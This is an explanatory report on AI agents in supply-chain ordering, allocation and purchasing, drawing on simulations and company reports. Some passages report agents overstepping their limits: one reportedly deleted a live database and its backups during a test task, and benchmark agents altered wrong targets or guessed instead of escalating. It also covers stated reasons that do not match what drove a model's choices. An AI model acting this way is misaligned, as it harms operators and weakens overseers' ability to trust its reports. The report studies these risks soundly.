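# AI agents in operational decisions: the risks of hidden reasons and unclear authority

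## What is delegated to AI agents, and how reasons and authority become unclear

An AI agent is an AI system, usually built on a language model, that pursues a goal by taking actions through software tools rather than only answering questions. Companies and public bodies now use AI agents for operational decisions, the recurring decisions in running an organisation, such as what to order, whom to serve first and how to reroute a late delivery. Supply chain management was an early use. In a survey by the consultancy BCG, 44% of companies were deploying AI there, more than in finance, human resources or procurement, although most were still using it for narrow tasks.

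*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) describes delegation as a transfer of authority, responsibility and accountability along with the task. Authority is the right to make a given decision, and it comes from an organisation or from the law. After a bad outcome, people usually want to know why the agent decided as it did and who had the right to decide. Both questions can go unanswered even when all the software worked as intended.

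### From objective to action

A person writes an objective into the agent's instructions, such as keeping shelves full at the lowest cost. The agent then collects data on stock levels, open orders and prices, as well as messages from carriers. Its language model processes the instructions and data and produces text, part of which specifies the next action, such as ordering 400 units from a particular supplier. The surrounding software turns that part into a tool call, which is a request to another program such as the purchasing system, and returns the result to the model. The loop repeats until the task is finished.

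A system other than the language model sometimes makes the calculation that matters. At the American freight broker C.H. Robinson, a quoting agent requests a price from a separate pricing engine, which calculates it from market data, and the agent then delivers the price to the customer, according to FreightWaves' *C.H. Robinson deploys a suite of AI agents into Navisphere*. A customer who wants to know why a quote was high needs an explanation of how the pricing engine calculated it, because the agent only passed it on.

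Errors in the data can also spread to other systems through an agent's actions. Foley & Lardner's *Agentic AI Liability in Autonomous Supply Chain Decisions*, a law firm's guide for manufacturers, describes a hypothetical agent that mistakes a data lag for a late shipment and pays for air freight, after which the original goods arrive on time. In another of its scenarios, an agent cuts safety stock based on outdated supplier data, and a production line stops when demand rises. In both cases, the model's reasoning could be sound given the data it had. The damage appears in a different system from the one where the agent acted, which makes it harder to trace.

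### Ranking, recommending and acting

Ranking tools put orders, customers or cases in sequence. Starbucks baristas used to make drinks on a first come, first served basis, according to Marketplace's *Why Starbucks is letting an algorithm decide the order drinks get made* (2025). An algorithm, Smart Queue, now sequences orders from the café, the drive-through, the mobile app and delivery services, while staff still make the drinks, according to Starbucks' *Supporting the moments that matter with artificial intelligence* (2026). Chief executive Brian Niccol wants customers in the café or the drive-through to have their drink within four minutes and considers 15 minutes acceptable for a mobile order, Customer Experience Dive reported. Smart Queue is not an agent in the full sense, but Starbucks also uses it to generate the pickup times in its app.

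Some tools recommend a decision and leave a person to make it. Microsoft's *Supply Chain 2.0* describes CargoPilot, an agent in the company's own logistics operation that compares transport modes, routes, costs, carbon impact and transit times and recommends shipments. Amazon announced a similar tool for warehouse managers, Project Eluna, in October 2025, with a pilot at a site in Tennessee. Managers can ask it where to move staff to avoid a bottleneck.

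Some AI tools carry out decisions themselves. C.H. Robinson uses agents to handle missed pickups in less-than-truckload shipping, where one truck carries freight from up to 20 shippers. One agent phones the carrier to find out what happened, and another decides what to do next. C.H. Robinson (2026) says the agents can make 100 calls and 100 decisions at once, and reports that it has automated 95% of its checks on missed pickups and saves more than 350 hours of manual work a day. Walmart (2025) says a system that automatically reroutes surplus stock to the stores that need it has saved more than $55 million. These figures all come from the companies themselves.

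An agent's recommendation differs from an action because of human review, a check by a person who has the time, information and power to change the decision. If the reviewer lacks any of these, a recommendation takes effect much as an action would. Automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough scrutiny, also weakens review. BCG expects supply chain teams to verify agents' plans and "usually approve" them. In software work, *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure from the AI company Anthropic that users of its coding agent approve 93% of the permission requests they see. Some of those approvals, perhaps most, were surely right, but a reviewer who approves so many requests probably stops reading them at some point. Anthropic gave approval fatigue as a reason for letting the agent proceed with fewer prompts.

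Organisations also tend to move their tools from recommending towards acting. *AI-Driven Supply Chain* (Bitiukov, 2026) counts more than 70 agents and applications in Microsoft's cloud supply chain and describes a progression from single agents to semi-autonomous chains of agents, and then to systems that execute an entire flow. Walmart describes its earlier assistants as "on a clear path toward greater autonomy", and its customer support agents already route enquiries, resolve common problems and increasingly handle whole tasks. Each step raises the stakes of an error. Tomašev and colleagues call for stricter controls on irreversible actions, such as a financial trade or an email to an outsider, than on a draft that a person can discard.

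### Where the reasons go missing

Reasons can be hidden because nobody settled them in the first place. A Walmart executive told CFO Dive (2026) that the company's supply chain tries to balance assortment, speed and cost. Most real objectives combine several goals in this way, and speed and cost conflict whenever the faster truck costs more. If the organisation does not say how much it would pay to avoid a day's delay, an agent's model determines that trade-off.

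A different problem is that the reasons a model states for a decision may not be what caused it. The model generates its explanation as text, and nothing in the process forces that text to match the computation that produced the choice. Researchers have tested for this gap in AI buying agents that choose between suppliers. Rerunning the same case with one fact changed is a more reliable check than reading the explanation. If an agent's stated reason for picking a supplier is quality, but it picks another when only the order of the list changes, then the order also affected its choice.

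Sometimes the reasons for a decision are lost because nobody kept a decision log, which records the inputs, instructions, actions and approvals behind each decision. Zhang (2026), in *Redesigning Supply Chains for Autonomous AI Agents*, imagines an ordering system that buys during a brief price spike, within its programmed tolerance. The invoices differ from the expected cost by 12%. The supplier insists that the order was valid, but the buyer's procurement team denies that the system was authorized to buy at that price. Without a log of the limits, data and rules in force at that moment, the two sides can only argue about interpretation, and Zhang expects small suppliers to fare worst. A log that stores only the agent's stated reasons would not help much either, because it would lack the evidence needed to check them.

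### One hundred units and three customers

An invented example shows how much a vague objective can leave undecided. A distributor has 100 units in stock and orders for 150. Hospital A wants 40, at a margin of £5 a unit. Retailer B wants 60, at a margin of £8, and under its contract the distributor must pay £10 for every unit that arrives late. Small firm C wants 50, at a margin of £12. The agent has been told to "minimise disruption to customers".

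| Rule | Hospital A | Retailer B | Small firm C | Margin less penalties |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pro rata | 26.7 | 40 | 33.3 | £653 |
| Highest margin first | 0 | 50 | 50 | £900 |
| Highest margin first, counting avoided penalties | 0 | 60 | 40 | £960 |
| Hospital first, the rest pro rata | 40 | 32.7 | 27.3 | £516 |

Ranking by margin fills C's order first and leaves 50 units for B. This earns £1,000, but the distributor loses £100 because ten of B's units are late, leaving £900. Counting the penalty makes each unit for B worth £18 (the £8 margin plus the £10 penalty avoided), so B's order is filled first and the total rises to £960.

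The most obvious measure of disruption, the number of units that customers go without, is 50 under all of these rules, so it gives no basis for choosing between them. Other measures do. If disruption means the largest percentage shortfall that any customer suffers, pro rata is best, since everyone loses a third. If it means whatever the contracts penalise, B must have its full order. If it means harm to people, the hospital probably goes first. If it means the number of customers who receive less than they ordered, the best allocation is one that is not in the table, with 40 units for A, 60 for B and none for C, which leaves only one customer short and earns £680. Highest margin first fits the instruction worst, though an agent could still defend it by arguing that a small firm has the least slack.

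So the agent has to pick a measure, which determines whether the hospital receives 40 units, 26.7 or none. This is a policy choice, though the distributor may think it delegated only a calculation.

There is some evidence that models bring their own policies to this sort of task, and that these policies differ. In *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) had 20 language models hand out jobs one at a time to 12 smaller models of unequal ability. Giving jobs to the strongest recipients raised the return on cost, while spreading them out raised equality, scored as 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality, so that 1 means equal shares. The 20 models scored between 0.42 and 0.64 on equality, all well below the 0.82 for random assignment. Limiting the length of a model's output shifted allocations further towards efficiency, while threats or temptations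 in the prompt shifted them towards equality. A simple written rule that gave each job to whoever had received the fewest beat every model on equality multiplied by return. The recipients were programs and the models are now more than a year old, so the spread between the scores matters more than the particular numbers.

The wording of the question also matters. In *Fair Like Us?*, Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave models a share of pirate treasure and asked them to judge it. In the written reasoning of three of the models, the standard of fairness depended mainly on the question. When the models could see everyone's share and were asked whether their own was acceptable, they reasoned about proportional shares or envy. When they were asked whether they would swap with another pirate, they reasoned about their own gain. Written reasoning calls for some caution because it is a model's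 own account of its reasons, but the models' verdicts also shifted with the information they received.

### The case for delegation

A human planner given the same one-line instruction would also have to choose a policy, perhaps favouring whichever customer rang last, and might never write it down. Vague requests are common between people, and Tomašev and colleagues point out that experienced staff overestimate what their juniors know and so leave things out. Han and colleagues note that people's judgments of fairness also depend on the framing of the question. People often decide with poor information, too. Before C.H. Robinson had its agents, teams spent over half the day chasing missed pickups by phone and on carriers' websites. When they could not find out what had happened, they sent another truck, but often the freight was still not ready or had already gone.

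The gains in speed and cost look real. C.H. Robinson (2026) delivers price quotes in 32 seconds and processes orders in 90 seconds. The company analyzed truckload shipments from January 2024 to January 2026 and found that those with AI-handled orders and appointments had 11% faster speed to market on average and 7% better on-time pickups. It describes these as statistical associations, and the AI may have received the easier shipments. BCG adds that human planners group products into categories to keep the work manageable and wait for the next planning cycle, whereas agents can plan for each product variant at any hour.

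Consistency is a weaker argument for delegating decisions to a language model than to ordinary software. Software with a fixed rule applies it to every order in the same way, but a language model whose allocations change with a cap on output length is less consistent. However, an organisation can replay a model's decision hundreds of times with one detail altered, which it cannot do with a human planner. If it did this and kept proper logs, it could end up knowing more about its agent's decisions than it ever knew about its dispatchers'.

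### Permission, authority and accountability

Permission is what a system's access technically allows it to do, whether or not it has the authority to do it. Ji and colleagues describe a 2026 incident at the company PocketOS in which an agent reportedly deleted the live database and its backups while working on a task in a test environment. This disrupted the car-rental businesses that relied on them. The agent's access allowed the deletion, but its task did not call for it.

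To measure how often agents overstep, the same researchers wrote 69 routine software operations tasks in 32 versions each, varying how clearly the instruction stated the action, how precisely it named the object and how far a mistake would spread. In 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs where an agent acted, depending on the agent and model, it changed the wrong object or did more than the task required. Vague references such as "the old one" were the biggest cause of wrong targets. Agents were barely more hesitant when there were signs that a mistake would affect shared systems. The researchers deliberately made most of the instructions vague and switched off confirmation prompts, so these rates don't represent everyday use. The agents could still have stopped and asked a person with more authority to decide, which is known as escalation, but they usually guessed.

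Conventional access controls do little about this. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) argues that they assume fixed users, explicit requests and unchanging scopes. Agents, however, pass tasks to one another and may hold authority only for a time. Access controls also do not establish accountability, the duty of a named person or body to answer for a decision and put it right. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) proposes recording ownership, which ties an agent to a responsible human, separately from delegation, which gives the agent a right that expires, such as the right to trade up to $50,000 between two set times.

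Suppose the distributor's agent sends 60 units to the retailer, 40 to the small firm and none to the hospital. It had permission to do this, because its account in the stock system could reserve any unit for any customer. But it had authority only if someone entitled to put a retailer ahead of a hospital had delegated that right, and an instruction to minimise disruption does not establish whether anyone did. The sales director may be accountable even if no one did. In *The accountability vacuum*, Medsker and Virmani (2026) rightly object to explaining such outcomes by calling the system autonomous, since people chose its objective, its permissions and its deployment. However, whoever typed the instruction may not have noticed that it contained a decision about the hospital. A rule that the agent must escalate whenever orders exceed stock would have referred that decision to a person before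 any of the 100 units left the warehouse.

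## AI agents ordering stock in a simulated supply chain

The distributor in the invented example had only 100 units because of an earlier decision about how much to order. Orders are hard to supervise because the goods arrive weeks later, so a mistake shows up late and often at a different company. *When Supply Chains Become Autonomous*, a *Harvard Business Review* article by Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, describes their experiments with AI agents placing every order in a simulated supply chain. On average, the agents had much lower costs than teams of students. In May 2026 the same team published further experiments in which identical games produced very different orders and costs.

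### The Beer Game and the bullwhip effect

The simulation is the Beer Distribution Game, which Jay Forrester developed in the 1950s to explain production swings at General Electric. Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week, every player receives an order from its customer, ships what it can and decides how much to order from its supplier. The factory decides how much to produce instead. Orders and shipments both take time to arrive. Holding a case of beer costs 0.50 a week, and a backlogged case, which a customer has ordered but not received, costs 1.00 a week. The players cannot talk to each other, and only the retailer sees what consumers buy.

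In the classic version, consumers buy 4 cases a week for four weeks and 8 a week after that. The retailer runs short and orders more than 8 to rebuild its stock. The wholesaler mistakes the larger order for a lasting rise in demand and orders even more, and so on up to the factory. Then the delayed deliveries arrive and every company has too much beer. The bullwhip effect is this tendency for swings in orders to grow as they move up the chain. Researchers measure it by dividing the variance of a company's weekly orders by the variance of the orders it receives. A ratio above 1 means the company amplifies the swings.

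One cause of the bullwhip effect is that people often overlook the supply line, the goods they have ordered but not yet received. Suppose a retailer is 8 cases below its target and orders 8 extra, which will take three weeks to arrive. If the retailer forgets about that order, it orders another 8 in each of the next two weeks and ends up with 24 extra cases instead of 8. *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings* (Joo, Cheon and Lee, 2026) traces this finding to a 1989 experiment by John Sterman, whose players gave the supply line only 34% of the weight they gave to stock. The bullwhip effect persisted in later experiments where players knew the pattern of demand and prices never changed. The business school IMD also describes a study of 15,000 firms between 1976 and 2009 that found no significant decrease in the effect.

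### Four agents in place of four players

In the AI version, four separate agents run the four companies, all using the same language model. Each agent receives a prompt with its own stock, backlog, incoming order, last order and last delivery, and replies with the number of cases to order. The researchers ran each set-up 30 times with the same demand, prompts and rules. They compared the results with those of 12 groups of Georgia Tech undergraduates, more than 100 students in all, who had played the game for 20 or 25 weeks.

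Over 20 weeks, the student teams averaged a cost of 3,207. Agents using GPT-5 mini averaged 2,142, and those using Llama 4 Maverick 2,080. An older model, GPT-4o mini, averaged 7,093, more than twice the students' cost. With a budget limit and shared data on consumer demand, Llama 4 Maverick's average fell to 1,063, 67% below the students'.

The lowest cost, 652, was 80% below the students' average. It came from Qwen2.5 3B, one of the smallest models in the experiment, which averaged 728 even without any help. Long and colleagues consider a capable model the most important factor in success. The move from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini, which cut costs by 70%, supports this view, but the Qwen result fits it less well.

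The newer models may have done better because they often used an order-up-to policy, according to Long and colleagues. An agent following this policy adds up its stock and its supply line, subtracts its backlog, and orders enough to bring the total up to a target. Because the total includes goods on the way, the agent avoids ordering the same 8 cases three times. The older models often gave no coherent rationale for their orders.

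### The student benchmark

The student teams' costs varied widely. The researchers excluded one team whose costs reached 208,920. Of the other 11, seven had lower costs than GPT-5 mini's average of 2,142, and four lost control of their stock and finished with costs between 4,733 and 8,785. The median was 1,735, so GPT-5 mini did better than the students' average but worse than their median. The pattern is similar over 25 weeks, where GPT-5 mini's average was 3,927 and the median of the six included teams was 3,528. (The published average for those six teams is 6,739, but their listed costs average 6,239.) The best Qwen configuration had an average cost of 652, lower than any student team's.

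Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity*, ran the game 32 times for each of several combinations of models. Their comparison with people depends on whether it uses the mean or the median. In one set of human games, the mean order variance was 8,434 and the median was 20. The mean and median were 31 and 14 for GPT-5 agents, and 58 and 23 for GPT-4.1 agents. GPT-4.1 therefore looks more than a hundred times steadier than people by the mean, but slightly less steady by the median.

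The agents seem to be good at avoiding the worst collapses. The researchers answer doubts about using students by saying, in effect, that experienced executives have also done badly at the game. They also qualify their conclusion that autonomous supply chains have arrived with "at least in the lab". But in the later work they conclude that agents can outperform human experts, which a comparison with undergraduates can't establish. A company would also want to know whether agents do better than its existing ordering software, which this experiment did not test.

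### The same game thirty times

GPT-5 mini averaged 3,927 in the 25-week games, but its worst run reached 8,644. The set-up was the same in every run. Language models generate text partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different stock orders.

The coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation as a percentage of the mean, allows this spread to be compared across models. Long and colleagues give a range of 13% to 46%, but that covers only the 20-week games. In longer games, Llama 4 Maverick reached 52%. The 13% belongs to GPT-4o mini, whose costs were consistently very high. Student teams varied more than the models, with a coefficient of about 90%, but they consisted of different people, while each group of agents used the same model and instructions. A company that deploys such agents gets one run, and its costs may be far from the average.

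The researchers call the growth of this instability "agent bullwhip". To calculate it, one picks a week, collects each company's order for that week from every run, and compares the variance of those orders between neighbouring companies:

Ψₖ(t) = Varᵣ(qₖ,ₜ) / Varᵣ(qₖ₋₁,ₜ)

Here q is the order size, k is the company's position counting up from the retailer, t is the week and r is the run. A ratio above 1 means the instability grows from one company to the next. Agent bullwhip is measured across different runs in the same week, rather than across different weeks in one run like the ordinary bullwhip effect.

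Here is an invented example with four runs, in which every company orders 8 cases on average.

| Orders in week 15 | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Variance across runs | Ratio to the company below |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Retailer | 7 | 9 | 7 | 9 | 1 | |
| Wholesaler | 6 | 10 | 6 | 10 | 4 | 4 |
| Distributor | 2 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 12 | 3 |

The two ratios multiply to 12, so the distributor's orders have twelve times the variance of the retailer's.

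In 30 runs with a small model, Qwen-3 4B, the retailer's orders in week 15 were nearly the same, while the distributor's and factory's orders differed widely. The spread across runs also grew from week to week within a single company, because a slightly larger order in week 3, for example, changes the stock and backlog in the prompt for week 4, which changes the next order.

### Variation from demand and from decisions

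Orders can vary because demand varies or because the agents decide differently in the same situation. The researchers separate the two with a standard identity in statistics:

Total variance = Var(average order for a given demand pattern) + average of Var(order, with the demand pattern fixed)

The first term is the demand-driven part and the second is the decision-driven part. Holding consumer demand at 4 cases every week eliminated the first part and isolated the second. Orders still varied, and the variation still increased further up the supply chain.

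A simplified mathematical model shows how this can happen. Each company multiplies its demand forecast by θ to get a stock target, and a random shock shifts the target each week. If the shock adds one case to the target, the company orders one case more this week. Next week it orders one fewer, because the extra case is already on the way. A shock with variance σ² therefore adds 2σ² to the variance of orders. The supplier can't tell these swings from real changes in demand, so it adjusts its own forecast and amplifies them by a factor of at least

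Γ = 1 + 2θλ + 2θ²λ² / (2 − λ)

where λ is the weight of the latest order in the forecast. With θ = 3 and λ = 0.2, Γ is 2.6. If every company has shocks with a variance of 1, the retailer's orders have a variance of 2. The wholesaler multiplies this by 2.6 and adds 2 of its own, which makes 7.2. The same step gives about 21 for the distributor and 56 for the factory, all with perfectly steady consumer demand. Even if forecasts hardly react to new orders, so that Γ is close to 1, the factory ends up with a variance of about 8, because each company adds its own 2.

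The calculation assumes that orders can be negative and that the shocks are independent, and neither is quite true of the agents. It still explains why the usual remedies for the bullwhip effect may work less well than expected. Smoother forecasts reduce the amplification, but they do not stop an agent from deciding differently when it faces the same situation again.

### Why majority voting failed

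A common way to make a language model more consistent is to ask it the same question many times and use the most frequent answer. The researchers tried this with 10 and then 100 samples per order, but neither removed the instability, and extreme orders still occurred.

Their explanation is that the model has no stable ordering policy. It overreacts to backlogs and neglects the supply line, and more samples only repeat the faulty reasoning. This explains the high costs better than the variation between runs, since a model that made the same mistakes every time would produce identical runs. Two other things probably contribute to the variation. If a model is almost evenly split between ordering 8 cases and 16, even a vote of 100 samples can go either way. An agent that ignores its supply line will also magnify any small differences that remain after the vote.

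### Budget limits, shared data and training

The budget limit capped an agent's total spending over the game. In the 20-week games, it lowered average costs by 25% for GPT-5 mini and 41% for Llama 4 Maverick, mostly by stopping panic orders after a company had run out of stock. Qwen2.5 3B's costs fell by only 3%. GPT-5 mini remained unpredictable, with its coefficient of variation falling only from 42% to 39%.

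The budget limit worked better on Qwen-3 4B in the 25-week games, where the researchers set it at twice total consumer demand. The budget limit figures in this table are calculated from the percentage reductions they report.

| Agents in the 25-week game | Average cost | Coefficient of variation | Worst of 30 runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 45% | 8,644 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4,026 | 52% | 8,912 |
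| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 26% | 2,847 |
| Qwen-3 4B with a budget limit | about 1,240 | 12% | about 1,570 |
| Qwen-3 4B after shared training | 952 | 13% | 1,353 |

The researchers knew total demand in advance, but a real company would have to estimate it. They acknowledge that a loose spending cap offers little protection, while a tight one can block orders needed to meet a real surge in demand. A cap also doesn't stop an agent from ordering too little.

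Some kinds of shared data also helped. When a central agent told all four companies the current week's consumer demand, costs fell by 18% for GPT-5 mini, 25% for Llama 4 Maverick and 38% for GPT-4o mini. Adding five weeks of history and an analysis of volatility helped GPT-4o mini a great deal, but the newer models did worse than with current demand alone. Information about inventory and goods on the way helped little and often made the bullwhip effect worse. Jiang and colleagues found instead that sharing the companies' inventories and backlogs reduced order variance with all four sets of models, and GPT-5's mean variance fell from 31 to 14. The results may differ because the agents in their games were told that demand was equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 8, so they did not have to work out whether it had changed.

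Small changes in wording also affected costs. When the researchers replaced the instruction to minimise total costs with one to minimise the weighted average of backlog and holding costs, GPT-4o mini's costs fell by 44%. Long and colleagues describe the effect on more capable models as negligible, but the detailed results are mixed. GPT-5 mini's average cost rose by 22%, Qwen2.5 3B's rose by 70% and Llama 4 Maverick's fell by 15%. Some of this may be noise, given how much the runs vary, but a manager who reworded the objective this way would not expect to have changed the ordering policy.

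The largest improvement came from further training by reinforcement learning, which makes a model's more successful choices more likely. At each training step, the researchers ran a group of games and scored every order by the costs that followed it. They compared each score with the group's average for the same company and week, then adjusted the model towards orders that beat the average. The training games used random demand and the test used the classic step in demand from 4 to 8, so the model had not just memorised the right orders. Average cost fell by 40%, and no order in any of the 30 test runs reached 100 cases.

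When the researchers trained a separate model for each company on that company's costs alone, the agents performed worse than with no training. They conclude that coordination requires cost information from the whole chain. But their best version of the shared training also scored each agent on its own costs, so the important difference may be that one model learned from the experience of all four companies. Either way, independent companies would have to pool data that they normally keep from each other.

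### Newer models

The models in these experiments are now old or very small. In November 2026, Joo and colleagues tested four newer ones: Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6.2 Sol. Their supply chain had an importer instead of a distributor, and a port between the importer and an overseas factory. Long's team had named the Beer Game in its prompts, but Joo's team never mentioned it, in case the models remembered the game from their training data.

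In normal weather, the ordinary bullwhip effect disappeared. With every model, each company's orders varied less than consumer demand. All four models also had lower costs than a formula that imitates human players, but higher costs than a simple order-up-to rule with fixed targets. Compared with that rule, costs were 4% higher for Terra, 16% for Sol, 44% for Opus and 77% for Sonnet. Much of the extra cost for Opus and Sonnet came from holding too much stock.

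A typhoon warning was harder for the agents to handle. On day 11, all four companies learned that the port had a 50% chance of closing for three days. A modest buffer at the importer, the only company that receives goods through the port, would have saved a little money. But with Sol, Opus and Sonnet, the retailer and the wholesaler stocked up too. The warning raised costs for Opus and Sonnet on all ten demand patterns in the test. For Terra and Sol, the average rise was small enough to be due to chance. Sonnet lost the most, partly because its wholesaler kept drawing stock from the importer while the port was shut. Sonnet also took the least account of goods already on the way, giving them at most 27% of the weight it gave to stock.

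Joo and colleagues set the models to a low level of reasoning effort and sampled each decision only once, so they could not measure agent bullwhip. *MANGO Arena* (Amar, 2026) provides some evidence from three small recent models in a different supply chain game, in which each company could lose sales and run out of cash. Amar reran games with GPT-6 Luna in which a fire shut down the supplier, using the same demand and prompts. In one game, the factory's bullwhip ratio was 6.9 the first time and 113.4 the second. In another, the supplier's ratio went from 8.0 to 134.2. These ratios are noisy because they cover only 12 periods, but the reruns changed the conclusion about the fire, which seemed to multiply the factory's order swings by about six in one round and to make no difference in the other.

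The newest large models appear to have solved the ordinary bullwhip effect in calm conditions, at least in a small simulated chain. It is unclear whether they have also solved agent bullwhip, since nobody seems to have run them through dozens of identical games.

### What the log of one run leaves out

In the invented table above, a manager who examined run 2 would find orders of 9, 10 and 10 cases. These look sensible, and each agent could give a good reason for its order. But in run 1, with the same demand, the distributor ordered only 2 cases. The manager couldn't discover this variance from even a complete log of run 2, because seeing it requires comparing multiple runs.

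The agents' stated reasons don't help much either. Joo and colleagues asked for a one-sentence reason with every order. During the typhoon warning, a Sonnet retailer typically explained that it was ordering slightly more than usual to build a small buffer against a possible port closure. That is reasonable for a single day's order, but over the five days of the warning, the four Sonnet agents together ordered more than twice the extra stock ordered by a rule that covered the expected shortage. In Amar's games, agents often explained that their stock and incoming deliveries should cover demand, then ordered nothing for a while and made up for it with a large order. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6 Luna ordered zero units in 39% to 60% of their decisions, and the resulting uneven orders disrupted the companies above them in the supply chain.

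A log can also record a decision that no agent made. In Amar's first round, 22 of 288 requests to DeepSeek failed, mostly because the model's reasoning exceeded the length limit before it answered. The software treated each failure as an order for zero units, which made DeepSeek look more erratic than it was. Amar now records failed requests separately. In a real warehouse, a shortage caused by a failed request would need a different fix from one caused by a bad forecast, and a different person might be accountable.

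To find the instability, a company would have to run its agents many times from the same starting point before relying on them. With GPT-5 mini's coefficient of variation of 45%, the standard error of the average is about 8% after 30 runs but 26% after three. A company can easily replay a single decision if the log contains the full prompt, but replaying a chain of decisions is harder because it requires a model of how the other companies would have responded, and each of them keeps its own records. If an agent's erratic order at the wholesaler causes a factory to build too much, the factory may see only that a customer ordered a lot and then stopped.

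### Evidence from real replenishment

There is little published evidence from companies that let language models place orders on their own. An AI agent running a shop in San Francisco has made ordering mistakes, but that is a single shop, not a chain of companies. *Rethinking Supply Chain Planning* (2025) describes a language model system, used in real replenishment work, that breaks planners' questions into steps and runs data tools to answer them. The paper reports that the system cut the time spent on weekly data processing and analysis by about 40% and raised the rate at which stock met demand by 2% to 3%. The system assists planners, so these gains do not show that an agent could safely place orders without them.

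Other experiments suggest dividing the work between language models and conventional formulas. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), a standard formula scored 0.78 and a language model 0.62 in one set of tests with steady demand, partly because the model treated random noise as a pattern. The model had some advantages when conditions changed. In one case it detected a shift in demand and raised its forecast from 100 to 220 units, and in another it used its knowledge that people buy blazers in spring and autumn. *Ask, Clarify, Optimize* (2026) tested a system in which a language model gathers the facts from a manager and a separate program calculates the orders. Across 70 scenarios, the system's costs were roughly 30% lower than when GPT-4o, an old model, made the decisions itself.

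A language model can also write the ordering rule instead of placing the orders. In *LLMs Can Design Near-Optimal OR Algorithms* (2026), where OR stands for operations research, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote programs for several kinds of inventory problem. When the researchers repeated the same request, the programs for simpler problems performed almost equally well, with a spread of less than 1.3 percentage points in two classes. For chains with several levels of stock, the spread was 6.8 points, so some instability remains. But it arises only while the company is choosing a program, so someone can test several versions and approve one before it places any orders.

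## AI buying agents choosing between suppliers

Since 2025, researchers have repeatedly tested how AI buying agents choose between suppliers, mostly in simulated shops, by changing one feature of the offers at a time. The agents generally respond sensibly to price and quality. Many agents' choices also depend on the order in which offers are listed, which offer arrives first, and sellers' praise of their own products, though the size of these effects varies greatly between models. An agent may not mention any of these influences when it gives its reasons for a purchase.

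### Randomising the shop

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) had AI agents buy one of several products of the same kind from a mock shopping page. They randomized the products' positions and which products carried labels such as "Sponsored", and also varied prices, ratings and numbers of reviews.

Real shops tend to put good products at the top of the page, so the product there may sell best because it is good. In the experiment, every product is equally likely to appear anywhere on the page. If products sell better in the top row over thousands of trials, the position must be the cause, whatever explanation the agent gives for its purchases.

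To measure the effects, the researchers used a standard model of choice that gives each product a score, u. The probability that the agent buys product i is

P(i) = exp(uᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ)

For Claude Sonnet 4, the label "Overall Pick" added 1.060 to a product's score, which multiplies its odds of selection by exp(1.060), or 2.89. A product with a 10% chance of selection has odds of 1 to 9, so the label raises its chance to about 24%. The score falls by 1.623 for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of the price. A seller whose product gains the label could therefore raise its price by 92% and sell as much as before, since exp(1.060/1.623) is 1.92.

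| Change to a product with a 10% chance of selection | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| "Overall Pick" label | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Rating 0.1 higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |

### List position

A product's position on the page had a large effect on how often agents bought it in this shop. Claude Sonnet 4 bought one product 4.5% of the time when it was in the bottom right corner, and about five times as often when it was in the middle of the top row. Moving a product from the second row to the first offset roughly a doubling of its price with Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, but only a 17% increase with Gemini 2.5 Flash. When the researchers replaced the page with a plain text list, the best position was first for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 but third for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Telling the agents to ignore position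 made little difference.

Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, tested 17 models on pairs of products in separate browser tabs. When the two products had the same price and rating, viewing one first made GPT-4.1 Nano 93 percentage points more likely to choose it and GPT-4o 40 points less likely, with no significant effect on GPT-5 or o3. A supplier therefore can't assume that being viewed first helps.

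Some experiments found little position bias. *Magentic Marketplace*, a 2025 Microsoft study by Bansal, Hua and colleagues, gave agents search results with three identical businesses. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose each position about equally often, while the much smaller Qwen3-4B chose the third business 57% of the time for restaurants and 67% for building contractors. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026), most models had less position bias than people did when choosing from randomly ordered titles. The bias seems to depend on the model and the format of the list, so a buyer would have to test its own combination of the two.

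### Order of arrival

Bansal and colleagues found a much stronger effect when offers arrived one after another. In their simulated market, customers' agents search for a business, exchange messages with the businesses' agents, receive priced offers and pay for one. The first offer won at least 60% of the time, and GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 took it every time in some conditions. The effect was weakest when GPT-4.1 hired contractors, choosing the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13%.

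The researchers estimate that responding first gives a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage. But the test measured how often the first offer won, not how much the customer lost. Taking the first acceptable offer is reasonable if the later ones are no better.

Another of their experiments suggests that customers do lose welfare, measured as the value of a suitable purchase minus its price. When agents received 100 search results instead of three, welfare fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 at minimal reasoning and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers suspect that agents with more options receive more poor offers early and accept one of them, but they did not test this separately.

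Speed matters less when there is only one seller. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) studied supply-chain bargaining over the surplus, the gap between the most a buyer would pay and the least a seller would accept. Buyers captured 54.1% of the surplus when they proposed first and 52.8% when they proposed second.

### Labels and wording

*A Cue's Hidden Price* (Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo, 2026) measured the monetary value of sales language. The researchers gave an agent two matched products, added a sentence to one product's description, and raised that product's price until the agent chose it only half the time. With GPT-4o, the claim that a product was a best-seller "chosen by over 10,000 customers" offset a price premium of 12.9%. A recommendation by audio experts offset 19.8% for headphones but only 1.9% for a coffee machine.

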